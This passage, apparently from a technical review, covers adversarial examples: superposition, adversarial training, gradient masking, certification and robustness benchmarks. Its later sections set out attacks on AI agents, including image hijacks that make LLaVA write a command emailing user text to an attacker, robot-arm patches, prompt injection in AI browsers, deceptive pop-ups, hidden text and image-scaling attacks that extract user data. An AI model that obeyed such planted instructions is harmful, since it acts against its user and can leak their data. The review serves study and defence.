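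Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, shows a similar effect without perturbations. A network can learn to classify normal images from another network's mistakes alone, or even from the labels that a digit classifier gives to pictures of clothes. The new network might therefore learn from the relabelled images only because their labels match the old network's answers, which lets it copy the old network. But the labels on Nakkiran's non-transferring examples also match the old network's answers, and a network trained on them learned nothing. The original team adds that copying could help with real photographs only if the copied patterns were already useful.

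*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) extends the question beyond supervised learning to networks that learn from unlabelled images. A pattern that helps only one style of training is less clearly a feature of the data. The 2019 experiments show that the perturbations carry usable information, but they don't show what that information consists of or how a network stores it.

### Too many features for the space

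A more recent explanation concerns storage. A layer with 20 units could give 20 features a direction each, all at right angles, and read each one without disturbing the others. Networks seem to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. ("Feature" here means something the network represents as a direction in a layer's activations, whereas for Ilyas and colleagues it is any function of the image.)

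When features overlap, activating one slightly activates the others. This interference is usually harmless because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2 to the target's reading, though none of the 400 has changed much. The small changes add up as in the linear argument, with features in place of pixels. The 400 features can be unrelated to the target, which would explain why the perturbation looks like noise.

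Three papers test this idea: *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025); *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026); and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026). Much of their evidence is causal, in that the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect on another, but most of it comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data.

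| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Superposition | Vulnerability | Toy |
| Gorton and Lewis | Robustness | Superposition | Toy |
| Gorton and Lewis | Robustness | An indirect sign of superposition | ResNet-18 |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Superposition | Vulnerability and the form of attacks | Toy |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Superposition | The form of attacks | Vision transformers |
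| Elimadi | Robustness | Which features the network keeps | Toy |

Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features a network represented in those units, which increased its superposition (representing more features than there are units). Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, though vulnerability dipped where networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

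Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet-18, an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few learned features at a time. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that heavy overlap between features would make this harder. The autoencoders did better on more robust versions of the network. The two could think of no cause other than less superposition, but the activations would also be easier to rebuild if adversarial training had made them simpler, so that they varied in fewer directions.

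Stevinson and colleagues designed a toy task in which they can recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, instead of relying on human judgement as is usual. Each input holds some evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). This match is less impressive than it sounds, because the main toy network is linear and its gradient is built from those same overlaps.

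Their result on transfer is more informative. Networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently when the inputs were uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Separately trained networks might therefore share errors because the data push them towards the same overlaps between features.

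Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the final classification in vision transformers and tested whether overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but narrowing the layer this much cut ordinary accuracy to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation was 0.16. In a network without the narrowed layer, it was 0.14 at the lowest weight decay and rose to 0.79 as weight decay increased. Overlap between classes seems to matter much less in networks with spare capacity, although overlap in earlier layers could still contribute. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

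### Does superposition replace non-robust features?

Elimadi tries to combine the two accounts. In his version of the toy model, 30 of the 100 features are large and 70 are small, and he calls the small ones non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop those 70 at all four settings he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them. He concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to represent.

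The design makes this outcome likely. The large features are 30 times the size of the small ones, so they count 900 times as much in the squared error the network is trained to reduce. The attack's budget is a tenth of the typical size of the whole input, which at these settings is at least five times the full value of a small feature. The network has no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means small, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use it for features that are predictive but easily reversed. Elimadi acknowledges that his definition is an approximation. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features that ordinary training would keep, but not that it removes non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

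Despite the title of their paper, Gorton and Lewis don't reject the relabelling result. They suggest that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they contain mixtures of useful features. That is possible, but Ilyas and colleagues' account explains more directly why a different kind of network should learn about real cats from the perturbations.

Non-robust features and superposition can each cause adversarial examples without the other. The example with two measurements has a non-robust feature but no superposition, since two dimensions are enough for two features. Stevinson and colleagues' toy task is the opposite case, because making the layer wide enough removes the adversarial examples without changing the data. The two accounts are therefore better seen as complementary, since one is about the patterns in the data and the other is about how a network stores what it has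 learned.

No one knows how much each cause contributes in a real image classifier. The most useful experiment would be to reduce superposition in such a network without adversarial training, then attack it. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do this in 2025. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer is easy to interpret, might now make it possible. If superposition is a major cause, that network should be noticeably harder to fool than the original.

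## What makes a classifier robust, and how robustness is tested

Informally, a classifier is robust if small changes to an image don't make it wrong. To test this, researchers must specify which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows, then measure how often the classifier errs. A complete claim includes all three, for example that a network still labels 46% of test images correctly when an attacker has its weights and may change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. That percentage is the network's robust accuracy, which in practice means its accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried.

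This example uses the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attack. They also tested it with perturbations computed on other networks. The table shows its accuracy with the budget fixed at 8 levels and the attack fixed at seven steps.

| Where the attacker computed the perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (unaltered images) | 87.3% |
| On a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
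| On a separate copy with the same robust training | 64.2% |
| On the network itself | 50.0% |

The 46% in the example comes from a longer, 20-step attack. Someone who didn't say what the attacker knew could truthfully describe this network as 86% accurate under attack.

A claim of robustness also means little without a budget, because every classifier withstands a budget of zero and none withstands a very large one. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey. A classifier must then give every picture the same label, so with ten equally common classes it would be right a tenth of the time. The paper reported 70% because its only test was the gradient sign method, which doesn't search for grey images.

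### Training on attacked images

The most successful way to make a network robust is adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version in 2013. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. A network with two layers of 100 units trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of ordinary MNIST test digits, compared with about 1.6% for networks of this size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The method helped only when the team also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits and reported no figures for how hard the network was to fool.

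The gradient sign method is much cheaper than an L-BFGS search, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new examples at every training step. They minimized the average of the loss on an ordinary image and the loss on the same image after one gradient sign step:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y).

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a larger network, it also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to 0.78%. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so its mistakes were hard to detect from its confidence.

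For logistic regression, the effect of adversarial training can be written exactly. If the label y is +1 or −1, an example is on the correct side of the boundary when y(w·x + b) is positive. The worst perturbation lowers this quantity by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with y(w·x + b) replaced by

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

so each example has to clear the boundary by an extra buffer. This resembles a penalty on the L1 norm of the weights, but it fades once the classifier is confident even after the subtraction, whereas an ordinary penalty never does. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a plain L1 penalty on a maxout network's first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left it with more than 5% errors on its own training digits.

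Mądry and colleagues restated adversarial training in 2017 as a single problem with two parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of allowed perturbations, L is the loss, and E is the average over images and their labels. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, the trainer chooses weights θ that keep this worst loss low. On CIFAR-10, they approximated the inner maximum by taking seven steps of 2 grey levels from a random starting point, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

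If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low enough loss on an image would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could change its predicted label. Gradient steps only approximate the maximum, so a low loss is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

The network also has to be large enough. A simple boundary may separate the training images but still cut through the cubes of allowed changes around them, and avoiding the cubes requires a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the multi-step attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

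### Why training against one step can fail

Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained against the gradient sign method had no robustness to attacks with many steps. The method's single step produces a narrow set of examples, which the network can learn to handle without becoming robust to anything else.

Suppose that, along the direction of the gradient signs, the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 3 halfway to the edge of the budget, and 0.1 again at the edge. A one-step attack jumps to the edge, where the image is still classified correctly. An attack with smaller steps finds the peak in the middle. Training against the one-step attack does nothing to remove that peak. It may even create it, because a loss that rises and then falls again by the edge lowers the training loss just as well as real robustness would.

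Goodfellow and colleagues' results may show a trace of this. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of digits altered using its own gradient and 19.6% of digits altered using the original network's gradient, though using its own gradient should have caused more errors.

The problem is smaller when the budget is small, because the loss is then closer to linear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network on ImageNet with a budget of 4 levels. Its robust accuracy was 50.6% when they used one-step attacks in the final phase of training, and 52.5% when they used three-step attacks.

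### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The overconfident networks in the 2013 PDF experiment did this by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masking.

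Some of these defences process the image in a way that has no usable gradient. If the processing barely changes the image, an attacker can ignore it when calculating the gradient and still get a good approximation. Others randomize the image or the network, which makes any single gradient unreliable, but an attacker can get a reliable one by averaging over many random draws. A few run such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, which an attacker can avoid by restating the search in terms of other variables.

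Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, without exceeding the budgets the designers had set. Accuracy fell to 5% or less for five of the defences, to 9% for another, and to 55% for the last. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks with a budget of about 8 levels, close to the figure they had reported.

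Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that following the gradient does not.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each of these should be impossible if the white-box attack is working properly. They warned that the list might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a complete test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence can pass all five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. Their argument mainly concerns defences that add random noise inside the network.

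Researchers now usually begin testing with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. One of the four uses random search instead of gradients, so gradient masking alone doesn't stop it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models with it and found that the robustness claimed for most of them was more than 10 percentage points too high.

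RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. It ranks each model by its lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. Its CIFAR-10 entries show why both kinds of test are useful. One defence, based on differential equations, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers added perturbations computed on the ordinary adversarially trained network it was built from. Such a drop is the second warning sign on the list. Three other published defences score below 0.3%, barely above the undefended network's 0%.

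### Proofs of robustness

A classifier that withstands one attack may still be fooled by another. A certified defence, by contrast, comes with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated size limit can change the classifier's label for a given image.

The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing. Instead of classifying an image once, it classifies many copies with different Gaussian noise added and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the underlying network labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "cat", where p is more than half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier will then answer "cat" for every image within a Euclidean distance of

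R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies.

The proof works because moving the image only moves the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share labelled "cat" can't fall far. The share falls most when the boundary between classes is flat and at right angles to the move, and this worst case gives the formula. The proof doesn't depend on the network's layers or gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.

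For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, this covers changing one colour value from 0 to 1 (length 1), but not changing every value by one grey level (length 1.52). To cover every change of up to 4 levels per value, R would have to be about 6.1. With p = 0.99, the noise would then need a standard deviation of 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white, which would leave nothing of the picture to classify.

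The certificate has other limits. Nobody can test every noisy copy, so p is estimated from a large sample, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the smoothed classifier labels a dog as a cat, that wrong label can still be certified. It does not cover a rotated photograph, a sticker outside the budget, or any image that has not itself been certified.

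Other methods prove limits on how far a change can spread through the layers. The Lipschitz bounds of 2013 did this too, but they were too loose to be useful. RobustBench includes one small CIFAR-10 network trained to make such a proof possible for changes of up to 8 levels. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the 32.24% that has been proven and the 32.64% measured under AutoAttack. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The most robust networks on RobustBench have much higher robust accuracy, but their figures are only upper bounds from attacks, so a better attack could still lower them.

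### Robust accuracy in 2026

The table lists the leading RobustBench results for two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), and Wang and colleagues' result for ImageNet. All budgets are L-infinity limits.

| Images | Budget in grey levels | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
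| ImageNet | 4 | 71.0% | 83.9% |

The record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen by nearly 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network, which scores 44.04% on RobustBench. The best network still misclassifies about a quarter of the small images under attack. As of April 2026, the newest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard dated from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting their models. The top CIFAR-100 entry dates from 2023.

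Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as one would expect if it stops a network from using predictive patterns that are easy to reverse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop for 186 robust models. The average gap to the best ordinary model was 12.0 points for CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, 29.5 for CIFAR-100 and 17.9 for ImageNet. These gaps exaggerate the drop caused by adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or more training data. The gaps to ordinary models of the same or a similar design were 7.6, 17.5 and 8.5 points.

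The cost for the CIFAR-10 leader depends heavily on the comparison. It is 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on RobustBench. That ordinary network had no extra data, however, while the leader also trained on 300 million computer-generated images. (Bunzel names a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, at 75.28%. That is its score under AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack lowers it to 73.10%.)

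### More data, larger networks and a ceiling

Much of the progress has come from larger networks and more training data. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images, and raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 71.0%. To reduce the computation, they began with shrunken images and two-step attacks, and used full-sized images and three-step attacks only at the end. Moving from their medium-sized network to a large one added only 0.2 points when they trained on ImageNet's usual 1.3 million images, but 2.2 points when they trained on a version with 13 million.

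The networks were trained only against L-infinity changes, but they also became more robust to other kinds of change. Against L2 changes of size up to 2, the largest network was 70.4% accurate, about 14 percentage points better than earlier models trained against L-infinity changes.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who built the CIFAR-10 leader, tried to predict how far scale can go. They trained many networks and fitted the loss under attack to a formula:

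L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images, so the first two terms shrink as the network and its data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both get. With perfect computer-generated images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the fit extrapolates far beyond any network trained for the study.

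To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team labeled the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of those, most of the labelers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

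Three people from the same team are a small sample, and the close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. But the study adds to the evidence that the standard CIFAR-10 test counts some reasonable answers as errors.

### Robust image encoders

A vision-language model can inherit robustness from its image encoder. LLaVA, an open model that researchers often use for such tests, normally uses CLIP as its encoder. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA fails almost completely under attacks of 8 levels. If CLIP is replaced with an adversarially trained version, LLaVA keeps some of its ability to describe images and answer questions about them. The replacement has to produce vectors close to CLIP's, because the rest of LLaVA was trained to use those.

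Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They took Wang and colleagues' large robust encoders and trained LLaVA's other parts to work with them. Under strong attacks, accuracy on questions about images was 11.7 points higher on average than with the drop-in replacements. CIDEr scores, which measure how closely captions match human-written ones, rose by 28 points.

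Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the whole vision-language model. This raised the score on questions by another 4.3 points when the model started with a robust encoder. When it started with ordinary CLIP, the training made it worse on both altered and unaltered images, so training the rest of the model doesn't seem to compensate for a fragile encoder.

A defence that takes less compute is to randomly transform each image before passing it to an ordinary model. In Malik and colleagues' tests, this raised performance under attack from almost nothing to roughly the level of the robust models, but their attacker had the model's weights and didn't know about the transformations. Athalye and colleagues had beaten randomized defences in 2018 by averaging over the randomness, so this result may not hold against an attacker who knows about the defence.

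The budgets in these studies are also fairly small. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a budget of 2 levels to test LLaVA with a robust encoder, and Malik and colleagues use 4 and 8 for captions and questions. The transfer attacks on commercial models in 2026 mostly used 16. Those attackers had less knowledge but could make larger changes, so a good score in the encoder tests doesn't show that a model would withstand those attacks.

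## From a wrong label to a wrong action

A fooled classifier or captioning model gives a wrong label or description. In an agent, software carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as clicks, commands or movements. A mistake can then change the model's next input and may take effect before anyone has looked at it.

### Games played from altered frames

The first experiments of this kind used video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked policies, which are functions that choose an agent's next action based on what it observes. They trained networks on four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders, using three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). Each network received the last four frames, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and assigned a weight or value to every possible move.

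The gradient sign method needs a correct label, and a game frame doesn't have one. Huang and colleagues instead used the move the policy rated highest, assuming that a trained policy usually plays well. The perturbation therefore pushed the policy away from the move it would otherwise have made. They altered every frame and averaged the scores over ten games.

Changing each pixel value by at most 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale often cut the score by half or more. This change is about a quarter of a grey level, so it disappears when the frames are stored as 8-bit images. An attack this small would work only for someone who could change the network's input values directly, not just the picture on the screen.

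A DQN policy always takes the move with the highest value, so its output changes only when a different move becomes the best, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues got around this accidental gradient masking by applying softmax to the values when they computed the attack. DQN policies were then the most vulnerable of the three types tested. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy did less damage, and even less if that policy had been trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the score significantly in most games. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), written independently at about the same time, also reports that very small perturbations easily fool such policies.

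The most damaging attacks at a given perturbation budget used the L1 norm, which lets an attacker change a few pixels by a lot. In one frame of Pong, the best such change drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. A person who saw only that frame might have missed it too. A similar change to a photograph might alter its correct label, but in Pong the score depends on the real ball, whatever the frame shows.

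### What the iCub robot recognizes

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) studied a physical robot, the iCub humanoid, because a machine that moves among people can do more damage than a program. Biggio and Roli later used this study to illustrate security evaluation curves. The 28 objects were seven kinds of household item, with four examples of each, and the robot's camera took about 20,000 pictures of them over four days.

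iCub's computer is too weak to retrain a deep network, so the network that supplies the features stays fixed and only the classifier on top learns new objects, from a human teacher. Melis and colleagues could make this system give any wrong name, or one they had chosen, such as a particular cup for a bottle of laundry detergent. The changes were barely visible.

They traced much of the problem to the fixed network. Moving each training picture a set Euclidean distance in an adversarial direction moved its features by 2.386 on average, over 100 times as far as the 0.022 produced by moving it the same distance in a random direction. The rejection rule tested on iCub changed only the classifier on top of the network, so it could not fully solve the problem. When the rule rejects a picture, iCub can ask its teacher for help.

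In one variant, Melis and colleagues changed only the pixels on the detergent's label. This made the change easier to notice, but an attacker could in principle print it as a sticker. The team did not make a sticker, and they tested only what iCub recognized, so the experiment did not show the robot reaching for the wrong object.

### Steering what a model writes

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how the open vision-language models of the time connected an image encoder to a language model. A language model normally turns each token into a vector. To add pictures, developers train a small "projection" that converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same kind, which the language model processes alongside the words of the user's request.

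The model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary, so every step is a classification. An attacker who has the weights can compute how the pixels affect the probability of a chosen answer. Gradient methods also work much better on pixels than on words, because they rely on small changes and a word can only be replaced by another word.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on four small open models, and in every trial they made the model produce toxic phrases they had chosen. The average perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.86 for LLaVA and 2.5 to 3.9 for the others. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ by a factor of three to five. They started from images of random noise, so the experiment tested how well they could control the text, but not whether anyone would notice a change to a photograph.

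They also distinguish two kinds of attacker. A malicious user wants the model to break its developer's rules and has no reason to hide the altered image. A malicious third party plants an image where an honest user's assistant will come across it. The second case matters more for agents, since the victim is the person whose accounts the agent can use.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) considered such an assistant, which would read its user's email, browse the web and act by writing commands for other software to execute. An image that controlled the assistant's text would therefore also control its actions. They computed images on LLaVA and tested them with requests they had not used to compute the images. The table shows how often each image worked at different L-infinity budgets.

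| Budget in grey levels | Writes a fixed sentence | Writes a command to email the user's text to the attacker | Answers as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 40% |

For the first two columns, the sentence had to match exactly, and the command had to be valid and contain what the user had written. A false belief was much harder to produce, perhaps because it has to affect the answers to many different questions consistently. The assistant was hypothetical, so the team checked the text of the commands, but no software ran them.

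Bailey and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls only part of a screenshot. A square in a fixed position covering 7% of the image produced the sentence 95% of the time but the email command only 4% of the time. A square covering about 13% produced the sentence 100% of the time and the command 79% of the time. If the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image to produce the sentence reliably, and at that size it never produced the command.

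The images also failed every time on a model the team had not used to make them. One image computed on two models at once worked on both, with success rates of 99.8% and 80.6%, but never on a third. Bailey and colleagues contrast this with attacks on image descriptions, which do transfer. Those attacks change the data in a picture, whereas an image hijack has to act as an instruction.

### Robot arms

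Since 2024, researchers have attacked models that turn camera images directly into robot movements. A vision-language-action model receives an image and a request such as "pick up the can", and outputs the next small motion of a robot arm. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenVLA, an open model of this type. OpenVLA describes each motion by three changes of position, three rotations and whether the gripper is open. It divides the range of each change into 256 steps and picks one, so moving the arm is again a classification problem.

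But neighbouring classes here stand for nearly the same movement. If an attack shifts the model's choice by one step out of 256, it would count as an error in a classification test, but the arm would still pick up the can. Wang and colleagues therefore designed their attacks to cause large errors in the motion or to turn it in the wrong direction. They put a small, colourful patch in the camera's view, and tasks failed up to 100% of the time in simulation and 43% in the real world.

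That attack used pictures from complete runs of a task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a different team (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 frames of runs that could last hundreds of steps. The attacker had enough access to the model to compute a patch but couldn't alter the model or command the robot, and the patch had to stay the same for the rest of the run. The attack succeeded in 72–90% of simulated runs with 40 frames, depending on the type of task, and in 33–83% with 10 frames. The three attacks from 2024 reached only 46–62% when limited to the same 40 frames.

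In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) made patches without knowing the model's design or which robot arm it controlled. The patches disturbed the model's internal representation of the scene and how that representation matched the instruction. As a defence, they retrained the image encoder to represent clean and altered pictures similarly, an approach close to the one behind the robust encoders already tried in LLaVA.

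All these patches are plainly visible. Most of the attacks also aim only to make the robot fail, which takes much less control than making it do a different task the attacker chose.

### Which notions carry over

The terms "budget" and "surrogate" mean the same for an agent as for a classifier, but a targeted attack on an agent is meant to produce a particular action instead of a particular label.

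A correct action is harder to define than a correct label. A photograph of a cat has the same correct label for every user, but the right action depends on what the user asked for. On the same screen, clicking "Buy" is right if the user wanted the item and wrong if they wanted to compare prices. Several actions may also be right, since an agent can often reach the same page through a menu or a search box. A perturbation that changes the agent's next click therefore does not necessarily cause an error. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the final score instead of counting changed moves.

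The attacker also has less control than someone testing their own classifier, who can alter every pixel of its input. A seller who uploads a product photograph controls only one rectangle in a screenshot, and may not know where it will appear, how much the browser will shrink it or what the user has requested. A patch on a table has to work from every angle as the robot arm moves.

An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent carries out the wrong action. The software has to accept the model's output as a valid command, and a later step may undo the damage. But errors too small to matter alone can add up over hundreds of steps. The percentages reported in studies so far can't be compared directly because they measure different stages of this process: a lower game score, a failed task, or the text of a command that was never run.

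### Instructions and pop-ups in plain view

An attacker may not need a perturbation to misdirect an agent. They can write an instruction on a web page, and the model may read it correctly but obey it as if it came from the user. Researchers call this prompt injection. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, gives a 2025 example from Fellou, an AI browser. When a user merely asked Fellou to visit a page, it sent the page's visible text to its language model, where that text could override the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser company Brave, blame the lack of a clear boundary between the user's input and text from the web.

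Deceptive pop-ups are a closely related attack. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added them to the screens of agents doing 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. They designed the pop-ups without using gradients. A typical one showed a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click and an "OK" button. Zhang and colleagues expected people to recognize and ignore the pop-ups, but five leading models of 2024 clicked on them in 86% of the steps in which they appeared, averaged over all the tests.

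The 86% figure depends on the generous assumption that the attacker knows what the user asked for. When a language model guessed the request from the screen instead, click rates in three set-ups fell from 93% to 54%, from 92% to 34%, and from 62% to 8%. Blank pop-ups drew between 0% and 4% of clicks, so the attack depended on the text in the pop-ups. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

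A low click rate per step can still be serious over a whole task. One agent received a stronger warning at every step, and the pop-ups were reworded to get around it. The agent clicked a pop-up in only 10.4% of steps, but at least once in 44% of tasks. In another example, the agent's written reasoning correctly described the box it meant to click, but its command used the position given in the pop-up, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed the error.

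Zhang and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether people can see an attack if the agent works with little or no supervision. Gilmer and others raised the same objection in 2018 about attackers who don't need to hide.

Perturbations, written instructions and pop-ups all fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, if "the correct answer" means the right action for the user. An instruction or pop-up acts through its meaning, so it may work just as well after an attacker rewords it or changes its typeface. A perturbation acts through the particular way a network combines pixel values, so the attacker needs access to that network, a surrogate for it, or many queries to it.

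### Text that a model can read and a person can't

Hidden text is nearly invisible, like the best perturbations, but it belongs with the written instructions because it works when the system reads the words. Chaikin and Sahib put faint writing on a background of similar brightness, where a person would hardly see it. When a user took a screenshot with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and asked about it, the assistant treated the hidden words as commands. The robot patches are perturbations that anyone can see, so visibility is a poor way to tell perturbations from written instructions.

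Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack that exploits how many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. The security company computed changes to a picture's pixels so that it looks harmless at full size but reveals a written instruction when shrunk. It used such pictures to extract a user's data from systems including Google's Gemini CLI. A person could also read the instruction if the system displayed the smaller picture.

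*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) describes the hardest case to classify. Models usually fail to read text that people struggle to read, and very small or heavily blurred instructions rarely worked on the stronger models. Balakrishnan and Mendapara then added a perturbation of up to 32 grey levels, computed on four surrogate encoders to bring their representation of the picture closer to that of the words. In a test with 50 pictures of tiny text, GPT-4o failed to read 35 without the perturbation and 10 with it. It mostly refused the requests it could now read.

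According to *Reading Between the Pixels*, Cisco's own account of the work, the change does not make the text legible to people. Neither account reports testing whether people could read it, and a change of 32 levels is probably visible even if the words are not. If Cisco is right, the attack belongs to both kinds, because the perturbation depends on how encoders process pixels and the instruction it delivers works through its meaning.

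Bailey and colleagues found the same overlap without looking for it. They optimized the pixels only to control LLaVA wherever the patch appeared, but recognizable objects and pieces of text emerged in the patches. Those patches also withstood added noise and JPEG compression unusually well, and the team suspects that the recognizable features controlled the model.

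## Experiments on web and computer-use agents

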